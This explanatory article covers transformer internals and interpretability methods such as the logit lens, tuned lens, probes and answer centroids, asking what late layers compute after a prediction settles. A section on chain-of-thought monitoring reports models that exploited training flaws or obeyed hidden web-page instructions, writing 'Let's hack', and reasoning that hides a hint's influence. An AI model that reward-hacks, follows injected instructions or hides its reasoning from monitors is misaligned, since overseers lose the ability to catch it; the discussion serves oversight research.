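# What language models compute after the answer is settled

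## What happens inside a language model before it writes a word?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. To choose each piece, it passes the text so far through a stack of processing blocks, dozens of them in current models, and uses the output of the last block. Researchers can often recover the coming word from the network's internal state well before the last block, but the later blocks still run. Knowing what they compute would help explain how these models work. It also matters in practice, because every block takes time and money to run, and because people who check a model's behaviour by reading its text may see no trace of the work inside the blocks.

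Nearly all leading models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. The question "What is the capital of Australia?" is enough to show how a transformer works.

### From text to vectors

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which the model processes instead of individual letters. Tokens are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, typically of about a hundred thousand entries. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper on a family of open models, gives an average of 3.94 characters of English per token, so the question about Australia comes to seven or eight tokens.

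Each token in the vocabulary has its own row in a large table of numbers called the embedding matrix. The model looks up the row for each token in the input and gets a vector, a list of numbers. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, each vector contains 8,192 numbers. From here on, there is one vector for each token position.

### What one layer does

The vectors go through the layers in order. The three sizes of Llama 3 have 32, 80 and 126 layers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 61, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). One run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

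A layer has two parts, attention and then a feed-forward network, and neither part replaces the vector that comes in. Each computes something from it and adds the result. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write out the update in a form that shortens to:

h_next = h + a + m

Here h is the vector that arrives at the layer, a is what attention computes from h, and m is what the feed-forward network computes from h + a. Both work on a rescaled copy of their input, which keeps the numbers in a manageable range. The vector passed from layer to layer is called the residual stream, or the state. After 50 layers, it equals the original embedding plus 50 attention outputs and 50 feed-forward outputs.

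Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this sum as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and layers can use each other's work only through it. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer subtracts it, and they found hints that some components do this to free space for new information.

Attention is the only step in which one position can draw on another. At every layer the model computes three more vectors for each position, called the query, the key and the value. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (Laus, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2026) describes the query as what a position is looking for, the key as what it offers, and the value as the content it contributes. To update the final position of the question, the model multiplies that position's query by the key of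 every position up to and including its own, turns the products into positive weights that sum to one, and averages the values using those weights. If "capital" and "Australia" get large weights, the question mark's position receives content from both. Each layer of Llama 3 70B does this 64 times in parallel, in units called attention heads, with different learned parameters in each.

The feed-forward network works on each position separately, with the same weights at each one. It accounts for about two thirds of a typical model's parameters (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, 2026). Some researchers have argued that it acts as a memory for facts. In a very simplified version of the example, attention gathers "capital" and "Australia" in one place, and feed-forward networks turn the combination into something close to "Canberra".

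No position can draw on a later one, because the model sets those attention weights to zero. Only the last position can therefore draw on the whole question, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) notes in discussing where to look for such computations. The model predicts the next token from the state at that position.

### From the last vector to a word

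After the final layer, the model rescales the last position's state once more and multiplies it by another table, the unembedding matrix. Out come the logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

probability of token i = exp(score i) / sum of exp(score) over all tokens

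Only the gaps between scores count. Adding 5 to every logit changes nothing.

The software around the model then chooses a token. *Failure by Interference* (2025) describes the usual practice as either taking the most probable token or sampling, which means drawing a token at random according to the probabilities.

The state is a sum and the unembedding is a matrix multiplication, so each layer's output contributes separately to the final scores. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) derives this decomposition, which is exact only if we ignore the rescaling. A small invented model can illustrate it. The model has four layers and a vocabulary of three tokens, in the order Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne, and its embedding favours none of them.

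| After | Layer adds to the scores | Running scores | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | – | 0, 0, 0 | a third each |
| Layer 1 | +1, +2, +1 | 1, 2, 1 | 21%, 58%, 21% |
| Layer 2 | +2, +0.5, 0 | 3, 2.5, 1 | 57%, 35%, 8% |
| Layer 3 | +2, 0, 0 | 5, 2.5, 1 | 91%, 7%, 2% |
| Layer 4 | −1, +0.5, +0.5 | 4, 3, 1.5 | 69%, 25%, 6% |

For layer 2, e³ ≈ 20.1, e²·⁵ ≈ 12.2 and e¹ ≈ 2.7. These add up to 35.0, and 20.1 is 57% of that.

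Sydney leads after layer 1. Canberra takes first place at layer 2 and keeps it, so the answer is settled at layer 2 (some papers write "saturated"). Canberra's probability still changes after that, climbing to 91% and then dropping to 69%. Layers 3 and 4 don't affect this word if the software always takes the top token, but if it samples, they lower the chance of a wrong city from 43% to 31%. A settled answer can also be wrong, as it would be if the model ended on Sydney.

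The table shows scores for the middle layers, but a real model computes logits only once, at the end. Middle-layer scores exist only if a researcher applies the output step there, a technique called the logit lens. Real models do show a similar gradual rise. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained a more careful version of this readout for eight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Over roughly the first fifth of the layers, the share of positions where the eventual top token already ranked first rose from 20% to 35%.

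### The next token starts again at layer 1

Suppose the software picks "Canberra". It appends the token to the text, the model looks up the token's embedding, and a new forward pass begins at the first layer. The input to that layer is the embedding of this one token, not the 8,192 numbers that produced the choice.

The model does keep the keys and values of all earlier positions, because attention at each new position needs them and recomputing them for every token would be wasteful. The software stores them in the key-value cache. It fills the cache for the whole question at once, then adds one key and one value per attention layer (strictly, per group of heads in each layer) for each new token. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers with 8 stored heads each, and every head has a key and a value of 128 numbers each. A formula from Tarasov and colleagues puts the total at 163,840 numbers per token, about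 a third of a megabyte at the usual 16-bit precision.

So a lot of the model's internal work stays available when it processes later tokens, even though that work never appears as text. But at a given layer, the model can use only the information from earlier tokens that it stored at that same layer.

Some of the newest models change parts of this design. DeepSeek-V4 carries four parallel vectors per position instead of one, and mixes them between layers with learned weights. *GHC* (2026) reports that several other recent large models use a simpler version of the same idea. Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, uses a method that its developer, Kimi, calls Attention Residuals. *Depth Memory* (2026) explains that each layer takes a weighted selection of earlier layers' outputs, whereas the standard design gives every layer the same plain sum. Kimi K3 also changes the cache. *The Capability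 Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) counts 93 layers in its published configuration, of which 69 keep a summary of fixed size and only 24 keep an index over the full text. These models still run their layers in order and produce one set of logits at the end, so the question about late layers applies to them too. However, methods that rely on the plain sum may need changes to work on them. The Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models that Csordás and colleagues studied use the standard design.

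### Reasoning that people can read

A model can name the capital of Australia immediately, but for a hard mathematics problem, current models usually write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the answer. Each step becomes input for computing later tokens. DeepSeek-V4 has one mode that answers directly and two that first reason at length, with special markers to separate the reasoning from the reply.

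Developers have models write out their reasoning mainly because it improves the answers. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) notes that written reasoning has a second use, since another model can read it and flag what looks wrong. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues for this kind of oversight. Models that exploited flaws in their training tasks, or that followed malicious instructions hidden on a web page, often wrote in their reasoning that they were doing so, sometimes as bluntly as "Let's hack". A monitor that reads the reasoning can catch cases that a monitor of actions alone would miss.

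Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect a model's written reasoning to be useful. The first is that models tend to reason in writing even when they don't need to. The second, stronger reason is that the architecture moves information only from earlier layers to later ones within a forward pass, and the cache does not carry it back. A result from a late layer can reach an early layer only if the model writes it out as a token, so a long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through the text at some point.

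Neither reason guarantees that the text is complete. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested open-weight reasoning models on questions with misleading hints. In 11.8% of the cases where a hint influenced the model, neither the reasoning nor the answer contained any acknowledgement of the hint. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also worries about whether the reasoning will stay readable. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) calls readable reasoning a fragile window that technical and commercial pressures could close.

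The late layers matter for more than efficiency. Someone who sees only the text misses little if these layers just refine the next word, but may miss more if they do other work.

### Thirty layers left over

If "Canberra" becomes the top-ranked answer at layer 50 of Llama 3 70B's 80 layers and keeps that rank, the model still runs the other 30 layers, because an ordinary transformer cannot stop early. Those layers might be doing several things.

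- They may refine the prediction. First place can be fixed while the order below it is not, and the rivals are often reasonable: a reply could just as well begin with "The", as in "The capital is Canberra."
- They may set the model's confidence. Doubling all three final scores in the toy example would leave the order alone and raise Canberra from 69% to 88%. Which of the two figures is better depends on how often such answers are right.
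- They may prepare later words. Layers 51 to 80 also write keys and values to the cache, and later tokens can read them.
- They may do work unrelated to the word at hand. Elhage and colleagues found that embeddings and unembeddings mostly involve a fairly small fraction of the stream's dimensions. A layer could write to the rest with hardly any effect on the next token.
- They may do little. Adding almost nothing is easy for a layer in this design, because the state passes through regardless, and developers fix the number of layers once for easy and hard questions alike.

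These possibilities are compatible. A single layer of Llama 3 70B contains 64 attention heads and a feed-forward network with 28,672 internal units, so one part could adjust the probability of "Canberra" while another stores information for the next sentence and a third contributes almost nothing. The mix could also differ between layers, or between easy and hard tokens. The architecture allows a late layer to write something useful to the cache, but that isn't evidence that training has led it to do so.

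## How can one tell at which layer the answer is settled?

A claim that Llama 3 70B "has" the word "Canberra" at layer 50 could mean three things, and each needs its own evidence.

Saying that a model has the answer at layer 50 could mean that the answer is decodable, so someone outside the model can recover it from the state at that layer. To test this, researchers fit a reading method on the states from one set of questions and count how often it identifies the model's answer on another set. It could also mean that the answer is settled, with "Canberra" in first place from layer 50 on, which researchers check by reading every layer from 50 to 80. Or it could mean that the model uses what the state contains. Reading the state can't establish this, so researchers change the state at layer 50, run the remaining layers, and see whether the answer changes.

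An answer can pass one of these tests and fail another. The state may contain "Canberra" in a form that no later layer uses, or "Canberra" may rank first at layer 50 but below "Sydney" at layer 60.

### The logit lens

A pseudonymous blogger introduced the logit lens in 2020, using GPT-2. In symbols, applying the output step at layer ℓ gives:

logit lens at layer ℓ = softmax(W · norm(h_ℓ))

Here h_ℓ is the state after layer ℓ, norm is the final rescaling, and W is the unembedding matrix. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, spell out what this leaves out. The model computes its real output from

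norm(h_ℓ + everything the later layers add)

and the logit lens sets the second term to zero. So it gives the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. It needs no training, and in GPT-2 its readings approach the final prediction fairly steadily from layer to layer.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that the method works only if a middle layer already stores a concept along the direction it will have at the output. Nothing in training requires this. Belrose and colleagues found that the overall pattern of variation in the states drifts across layers, and that a few dimensions with very large values can distort the reading. The method also treats the later layers' contribution as zero, which is a poor approximation if that contribution is far from zero on average.

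The resulting errors can be large. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, two older open models, the logit lens's top token in more than half of the layers was often the input token, which is rarely a plausible next word. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens systematically favoured some tokens. Averaged over a large body of text, its probabilities differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ by 0.0068 bits.

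### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues correct for this with one affine map per layer, meaning a matrix multiplication followed by adding a constant vector:

tuned lens at layer ℓ = logit lens applied to (A_ℓ · h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

The vector b_ℓ represents what the later layers add on average, and the matrix A_ℓ converts the coordinates of layer ℓ into those of the last layer. Training keeps the model frozen and adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ until the lens's probabilities match the model's final probabilities as closely as possible. Because the target is the model's own output and not the true next word, training does not reward the lens for learning facts that the model lacks.

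The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted text better at every depth. The team also tested whether it relies on the same information as the model. They searched for the directions in the model's internal state that most affected the lens's prediction, erased each one, and measured how much the model's output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's effect on the lens and its effect on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and every direction that mattered for the lens's prediction also mattered for the model's output.

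Fitting the lens to the final output brings a problem of its own. On prompts that need an unspoken intermediate step, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* reports, critics have found that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the final answer. Take a question about the capital of the country whose largest city is Sydney. At some layer the state might contain "Australia" and nothing yet about Canberra. But the two go together, so a lens fitted to predict the output could show "Canberra" there anyway. A logit lens can therefore date an answer too late, and a tuned lens can date it too early. (The newer Jacobian lens, described in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, replaces the fitted map with a measured average effect on later output.)

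All these lenses can also miss information, because they express a state as a ranking of vocabulary tokens. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that information the model relies on may never appear as a top token.

### When a top token counts as settled

The term "saturation" for a settled prediction comes from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022). In the paper's example, the ranked candidates are cow, cat, dog, goat before an update and dog, cat, goat, horse after it. If "dog" then stays in first place until the last layer, the update is a saturation event.

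Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, state this formally and extend it to the second and third choices. Let top(ℓ) be the token that ranks first in the reading at layer ℓ of a model with N layers. The saturation layer is the earliest layer before the last for which

top(ℓ) = top(ℓ + 1) = … = top(N)

In one of their examples from GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, "toy" takes first place at layer 44 and keeps it.

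The definition of saturation refers to every later layer, including the last, so nobody can establish it until the forward pass has finished. In the previous section's four-layer toy model, the scores after layer 3 were 5 for Canberra, 2.5 for Sydney and 1 for Melbourne, and layer 4 left Canberra in front. If layer 4 had instead subtracted 3 from Canberra's score and added 1 to Sydney's, the final scores would have been 2, 3.5 and 1, and the model would have answered "Sydney". Canberra would then never have been the settled answer, even though the readings at layers 1 to 3 would have been the same, with Canberra at 91% after layer 3.

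Because the weights are fixed, the information available after layer 3 determines what layer 4 will add, but to find out what that is, one must either run layer 4 or guess from similar cases. Geva and colleagues tried guessing in a 16-layer model, using the groups of feed-forward components that were most active at each layer. When their rule declared the prediction settled, the later layers would have left the word unchanged 94.1% of the time. Stopping there allowed skipping 20% of the layers on average.

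Two findings make me-too readings of a settled token risky, even with the full run in hand.

An early layer's top guess can match the model's final word even if the model has done no work on the question. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) applied the tuned lens to Pythia-6.9B and found that more than 75% of the top tokens at the first layer were among the ten most frequent tokens in English text, compared with only 33% of the model's final predictions. Later layers replaced 60% to 80% of early top guesses. If the model is about to write "the", that word may lead from the start simply because it is common. To check that the lens was not producing this pattern, the team retrained it with a thousandth as many updates from the most frequent token, and that token still dominated the early layers.

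Lioubashevski and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL random weights, and its top tokens still stopped changing before the last layer. Because this model was untrained, a stable top token does not by itself show that a model has computed an answer.

The layer at which an answer appears settled also depends on the lens. Belrose and colleagues compared the layer at which Pythia 12B settled each question with the point in training at which it had learned to answer that question consistently. One would expect harder questions to be both settled and learned later, giving a positive correlation. On a task of judging whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation was 0.585 with the tuned lens but −0.340 with the logit lens.

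### The layer where multiple-choice answers fall into place

Answers to multiple-choice questions are easier to follow through the layers because only a few tokens compete. In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave four models 100 questions from each of four datasets and used the logit lens to rank the options A to D at every layer. For each model and dataset, they averaged the rank of the model's final choice over all the questions at each layer. Their "hard decision layer" is the layer where this average improves most steeply.

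The layer where the answer settled was 56% of the way through Llama-3.1-8B (layer 18 of 32), 62.5% through Mistral-7B, 69% through Qwen3-4B and 80% through Granite-3.3-2B. On common-sense questions, the accuracy of Qwen's readings rose from 26%, about chance, to 87% at this layer, and the final output scored 86%. The position hardly moved when the researchers changed the dataset, fine-tuned the model or offered three or five options. There were exceptions, such as a set of graduate-level questions that shifted it from layer 18 to 23 in Llama.

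From the decision layer on, the ranking stays largely fixed in Qwen but not in Llama. Llama's accuracy on the common-sense questions was 24% before the decision layer, 63% just after it, and 80% at the end. The option Llama would finally choose had an average rank of 1.52 at the decision layer, so another option was ahead in at least 17% of cases. The decision layer cannot serve as a saturation layer, because it marks the steepest change in an average rather than the last change on a single question.

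The choice of answer labels also matters. When Roman numerals replaced letters, Qwen's accuracy rose from 57% at the decision layer to 77% at the end, so many answers were still changing after the decision layer.

Gupta and colleagues have causal evidence for a similar transition. They took the state at the answer position while Pythia-6.9B was judging whether a text was positive or negative, and used it to replace the state at the same layer while the model answered a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with one of the letters after a swap in the early layers, but it answered "positive" or "negative" after a swap beyond a transition in the middle of the network, so by then the state was controlling the output. The position of this transition agreed well with a separate estimate they made using the tuned lens.

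### What a probe can find and the model may ignore

A lens shows only next-token predictions. To look for other information in the state, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes the state as input and predicts some property, such as whether a statement is true. If the probe does well on new examples, the property is decodable.

A main limitation of probing, according to *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), is that the model does not always use the features a probe finds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a state can also contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer accesses.

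Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured this gap in Gemma-2-9B. They told the model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and examined a probe that reads truth from its state. They used a second network to split the state into 16,384 features, then ranked these by how closely they matched the direction the probe reads and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high in both flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only for their match with the probe and 1% for random features. When the team repeated the test with five random seeds, the first two figures were closer, at 10.5% and 5.9%.

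Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, found an even wider gap in six Pythia models, each examined at eight points in training. From the earliest point on, a probe could almost perfectly read the variable that a task depended on. Xun then pushed the state along the direction the probe had learned. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training point, this affected the answer no more than a push in a random direction. Xun acknowledges that the test is narrow, because the model may use the same information along other directions or at several layers together.

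### Answer centroids

Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, tests reading and use on the same states. The study covers 2,256 facts from Wikidata, with 62 possible answers: 24 countries, 16 cities, 12 languages and 10 sports. Four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters answered questions like "What country is Aníbal Ponce a citizen of?", and Rana recorded the state at the last position of the prompt after every layer.

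For each answer and layer, Rana averaged the states of all the training questions to which the model gave that answer, right or wrong, to get the answer's centroid. A test question counts as readable if its state is closer to the centroid of the model's answer than to any other centroid of the same kind. Rana first rescaled the states so that a few large dimensions wouldn't decide every distance. The test questions are about different people, towns and films from the training questions.

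Readability jumped within a single layer in all four models. Rana calls this the onset layer.

| Model | Onset layer | Readability one layer earlier | At onset | Peak | Wrong answers corrected at 90% depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 of 32 (47%) | 32% | 71% | 94% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 of 28 (71%) | 28% | 67% | 92% | 94% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 26 of 42 (62%) | 35% | 83% | 92% | 97% |
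| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 16 (62%) | 35% | 74% | 86% | 83% |

When Rana shuffled the answers between questions, readability fell to 6–8%. A reader that had only the spelling of the question reached 11–18%. Centroids built from one type of question also worked on others. For example, a country's centroid learned from questions about people identified that country in questions about towns. When Rana removed from every state the directions that the model uses to output the 62 names, readability in Llama-3.1-8B stayed at 94%. A logit lens reading of those names would therefore miss much of the information about the answer. Rana's tests can't show whether that information is a plan to say the word, stored in another form.

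The last column of the table comes from the intervention. Rana took questions that the model had answered wrongly and shifted the state at one layer:

new state = old state + (centroid of the right answer − centroid of the answer given)

The remaining layers then ran as usual. At 90% of depth, the centroid moves produced the right answer in 83% to 97% of cases. Random moves of the same length did so in 2% to 4%, although they often changed the reply to something else. Before the onset, the centroid moves produced the right answer in 0% to 1% of cases.

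The figures for late layers are weaker evidence than they look, because at 90% of depth the move is almost half of the state's length and, so close to the output, may simply write in the new answer. Rana concedes this and relies more on the contrast between layers before and after the onset. Early moves are smaller because the centroids are closer together there, but their size does not explain why they fail. In Llama-3.2-1B, a move of 17% of the state's length corrected 36% of wrong answers at the onset layer and at most 2% before it. Even a 44% move before the onset did no better than a random one.

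One layer before the onset, about a third of the answers were already decodable, yet moving the state toward the correct centroid had almost no effect. Rana suggests that the answer may reach the last position only at the onset and overwrite whatever was there, but has not tested this.

The model's state can also be close to the right answer when its reply is wrong. Some wrong replies were near misses, meaning the model chose correctly when given four options. In these cases, the right answer's centroid typically ranked first or second by closeness to the state at the onset layer. For questions the model also got wrong as multiple choice, it typically ranked between fourth and eighth.

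Rana did not track whether the top token changed after the onset, so these results don't show that the onset is a saturation layer. The studies of 8-billion-parameter Llama models suggest how far apart the measures can be. Centroids became readable at layer 15, and the ranking of multiple-choice options improved most at layer 18. Using the tuned lens on the slightly older Llama 3, Gupta and colleagues found that one-token facts surfaced around layer 20. The questions differed too, so the order is only suggestive, but the layer where the answer appears clearly depends on what one measures.

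### Longer answers

Most of this evidence comes from questions with a short answer from a known list, and the pattern seems weaker elsewhere. Even within Rana's set, readability jumped by only 7 to 19 percentage points for sports, compared with 41 to 52 for the other kinds of answer. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal also studied Qwen as it wrote out solutions to mathematics problems. The top token still tended to stabilise around the decision layer, but the change was less pronounced and the other candidates showed no clear pattern.

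An answer of several tokens has no single layer at which it settles, because each token gets its own forward pass. In three-token facts such as "New York City", Gupta and colleagues found that the first token became the top-ranked prediction around layer 27 of Pythia-6.9B's 32, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Words such as "the" first ranked top at about layer 5 on average, and nouns and verbs closer to layer 20. A token can lose the top rank again, but the layers at which tokens reached a given rank for the last time followed a similar pattern. In ordinary text, then, the number of layers left after the prediction settles changes from one token to the next. When a model reasons in writing, its final answer may also become fixed partway through the text, at a point measured in tokens instead of layers.

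## What do the remaining layers do to the prediction?

The remaining layers seem mostly to adjust probabilities. The most detailed evidence comes from Csordás and colleagues, who worked mainly with the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B and repeated their main tests on other Llama and Qwen models. Most of their tests use only ten problems from GSM8K, a collection of school-level maths word problems. They compared the first half of the network with the second half for every token, so some of their "late" layers run before the answer is settled and some after.

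### Smaller additions

Csordás and colleagues first measured the length of the vector that each layer adds, relative to the state it joins:

relative contribution = |a + m| / |h|

As before, h is the state entering a layer, and a and m are what attention and the feed-forward network add to it. The ratio stayed roughly level through the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers. Attention's contribution fell the most.

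The measured drop is abrupt, whereas a gradual decline would be unsurprising. The state grows longer as layers add to it, and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, discourages later layers from making proportionally larger additions.

The direction of the additions changes at the same place. If a layer's vector points partly the same way as the state, the layer strengthens something already there. If it points partly the opposite way, the layer erases something, and if it is perpendicular, the layer writes something new. After an initial stretch of strengthening, most layers in the first half tended to erase, while those in the second half strengthened. If a layer added only a scaled copy of the state, the logit lens's reading at that layer would not change, because the rescaling removes the overall length, but later layers' additions would have less effect on the longer state.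 To change the reading itself, a layer must strengthen some parts of the state more than others. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is coarse. If a layer erases one thing and writes another, only the erasing shows up.

### Skipping one layer at a time

A small addition could still matter a great deal to the layers that read it. To test this, the team ran each prompt twice, once normally and once without layer s, so that the next layer received the state that layer s would have received. For each later layer l, they then compared what it added in the two runs:

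effect of s on l = |u_l − ū_l| / |u_l|

In this formula, u_l is the vector that layer l adds in the normal run, and ū_l is the one it adds when layer s is missing. A value of 0 means layer l adds the same vector either way. A value of 1 means the difference between the two vectors is as long as u_l. For each pair of layers, the team kept the largest value over all tokens and prompts, since a deep computation might need a particular late layer only occasionally.

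Skipping a layer changed much of what later layers added if the layer was in the first half of the model, but little if it was in the second half. Yet skipping a second-half layer changed the model's final probabilities about as much as skipping an early one. The second-half layers hardly build on one another and appear to work in parallel, each using information that the first half left in the state and adding its own correction to the scores.

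Keeping the largest value strengthens the finding that late layers have little influence on each other, because even the largest influence was small. But the measure compares only vector lengths, so it could miss a short vector that carried one specific fact to a later layer.

The team then separated a layer's effect on the current token from its effect on future ones. They picked a random position in the text, skipped the layer only up to that position, and measured the effect only after it, so any effect had to travel through attention. Skipping second-half layers barely changed the processing of later tokens, apart from a few layers at the very top, and it changed the predictions for those tokens much less than skipping first-half layers did. This suggests that late layers mostly served the current token in these problems, but it doesn't settle whether they ever prepare later ones.

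Results from the logit lens agreed with this. The lens's probabilities began to approach the model's final ones around the middle of the network, and its top five tokens began to overlap with the final top five. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the network refines the probability distribution for the current token. They consider this wasteful because only the top few probabilities matter in most practical uses.

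However, "refine" here covers both choosing the top prediction and adjusting the output after that choice. If the overlap only starts to grow at the midpoint, then for many tokens the final prediction becomes the top-ranked one in the second half, at least as measured with the logit lens.

### How a layer can matter without changing the word

The four-layer toy model from the first section helps explain how a layer can affect the output but not the answer. In that model, Canberra led Sydney and Melbourne from layer 2 onward. Suppose we skip one of the two remaining layers while the others add the same amounts as before. The last column gives |y − ȳ|, the length of the change in the probabilities, which is the measure Csordás and colleagues used for the effect on the output.

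| Layer skipped | Final scores | Probabilities | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 3, 1.5 | 69%, 25%, 6% | – |
| Layer 4 | 5, 2.5, 1 | 91%, 7%, 2% | 0.29 |
| Layer 3 | 2, 3, 1.5 | 23%, 63%, 14% | 0.60 |

Removing layer 4 changes the probabilities considerably, but the answer is still Canberra. If layer 3 is removed instead, the model answers Sydney, even though Canberra was already ahead before layer 3 ran. In the full model, layer 3 widens Canberra's lead and layer 4 then narrows it. An answer settled at layer 2 keeps its lead when all the later layers run, but removing one of those layers may change the answer.

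In real models the margin usually survives. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, without retraining. The models typically kept 72% to 95% of their top predictions. But removing the first layer ruined every model's output, and the final layers were also sensitive. Swapping two neighbouring layers in the middle did less harm than deleting one of them. This fits the idea that these layers work side by side, because if layer 30 depended on the result of layer 29, swapping them should do about as much damage as deleting one.

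### Raising some words and lowering others

Lad and colleagues propose that a forward pass has four stages. Early layers join the pieces of words and names. The next layers build features, such as which sense of "bank" a sentence uses. From about the midpoint, layers turn these features into candidate words, and the last layers refine the prediction.

Their evidence for the last two stages comes from neurons, the individual units of the feed-forward networks. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the state, scaled by how active the neuron is. Multiplying that vector by the unembedding matrix shows which tokens' scores the neuron raises or lowers. Most neurons have a diffuse effect, but some, which the team calls prediction neurons, strongly raise the scores of a small set of tokens, and others, called suppression neurons, strongly lower the scores of a small set.

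Prediction neurons began to appear around the midpoint and were most common at roughly 85% of depth. Near the end, they became scarcer and suppression neurons outnumbered them, while the logit lens's probabilities kept getting closer to the model's final probabilities. The feed-forward networks' additions also grew in these last layers, which fits the late rise that Csordás and colleagues saw in Llama. So the final layers may sharpen the prediction largely by making unwanted tokens less likely.

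That account rests on counting neurons by their weights, which doesn't measure how often or how strongly they fire. The largest model studied had 6.9 billion parameters. Lad and colleagues present the four stages as a hypothesis, and they renamed the last one from "residual sharpening" to "residual calibration" in the conference version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. The names suggest different jobs, since sharpening makes a model more confident and calibration could make it less so.

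### Second place, then third

Unlike the work above, Lioubashevski and colleagues isolate the layers after the top token is settled, and they find that those layers settle the lower-ranked tokens in order of rank. They define the k-th saturation layer as the layer after which the k-th-ranked token no longer changes. In the GPT-2 XL example where "toy" settles in first place at layer 44 of 48, "ball" settles in second place at layer 45 and "ribbon" in third at layer 46.

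The data are less regular than the example. The team analysed 60,000 tokens from news articles and used only those whose top token settled by 85% of depth, to leave enough layers to study. This rule would have excluded "toy", which settles at 92%. On average, lower positions settled later, through the fifth. To measure how regular the order is, the team compared every pair of positions for each token. A pair counted as agreement if the higher position settled first, and as disagreement if it settled later or the two tied. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average was 0.187, equivalent to about 59% of pairs in the right order. None of 1,000 random shuffles scored as high, so the tendency is real, but it is far from reliable for individual tokens.

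Counting ties as disagreement matters because the definition nearly guarantees that second place can't settle before first. When a new token takes the lead, it usually comes from second place or pushes the old leader into second place, so the second-place token changes at the same layer. That token could stay the same only if the new leader came from third place or lower and the old leader fell below second. The definition doesn't explain why the runner-up so often keeps changing for several more layers.

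Lioubashevski and colleagues suggest that the model chooses the top token, then the second, and so on, as separate tasks with something like a switch between them. They offer two pieces of evidence.

One test used a probe, a simple classifier trained to read from a single state which position the model was currently "working on", from first to fifth. It was right 91.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The examples were balanced so that every layer was equally common in each class, which prevented the classifier from using depth as a clue.

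The other is an intervention on pairs of positions in the same text where GPT-2 XL predicted the same next word, but the prediction settled at very different depths. After "wanted", for instance, the prediction settled on "artist" at layer 25, but after "the" it did so only at layer 40. When they fed the state from layer 25 at "wanted" into layer 26 at "the", the prediction at "the" settled at layer 26. Over 200 such pairs, this usually worked if the transplanted state came from the layer where the prediction had settled or a later one, and almost never if it came from an earlier layer.

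The result is striking, but it doesn't show that the layer 25 state contains a separate signal that the first task is over. The transplanted state also carries the lead that "artist" already had, which lasted through the remaining layers in the original position. That lead would probably last fairly often in the new position too, even without a separate signal.

### The untrained network

The same paper contains the finding that is hardest to reconcile with a learned procedure. In the paper's version of GPT-2 XL with random weights, top tokens also settled before the last layer, and the runners-up followed in order up to the fourth position. The probe also identified the current position with 86.1% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing among the three classes that had enough data. An untrained network has learned nothing about which words are likely, so it can't be computing a good second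 choice.

They take this as a sign that the order is intrinsic to the architecture. An ordinary mechanism could explain it. As the state grows, each new addition tends to disturb the ranking less. The highest scores in a large vocabulary also tend to be further apart than those just below, since extreme values are rare. Small disturbances would therefore keep changing which tokens rank fourth and fifth after they had become too weak to change which ranks first. This mechanism doesn't require training. The explanation is only plausible, because nobody has yet traced the effect to particular components.

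Training does strengthen the order, which scored 0.187 on the strict measure in the trained model and 0.082 in the random one, a more than twofold difference. The probe accuracies are much closer, but they are hard to compare because one classifier chose among five options and the other among three.

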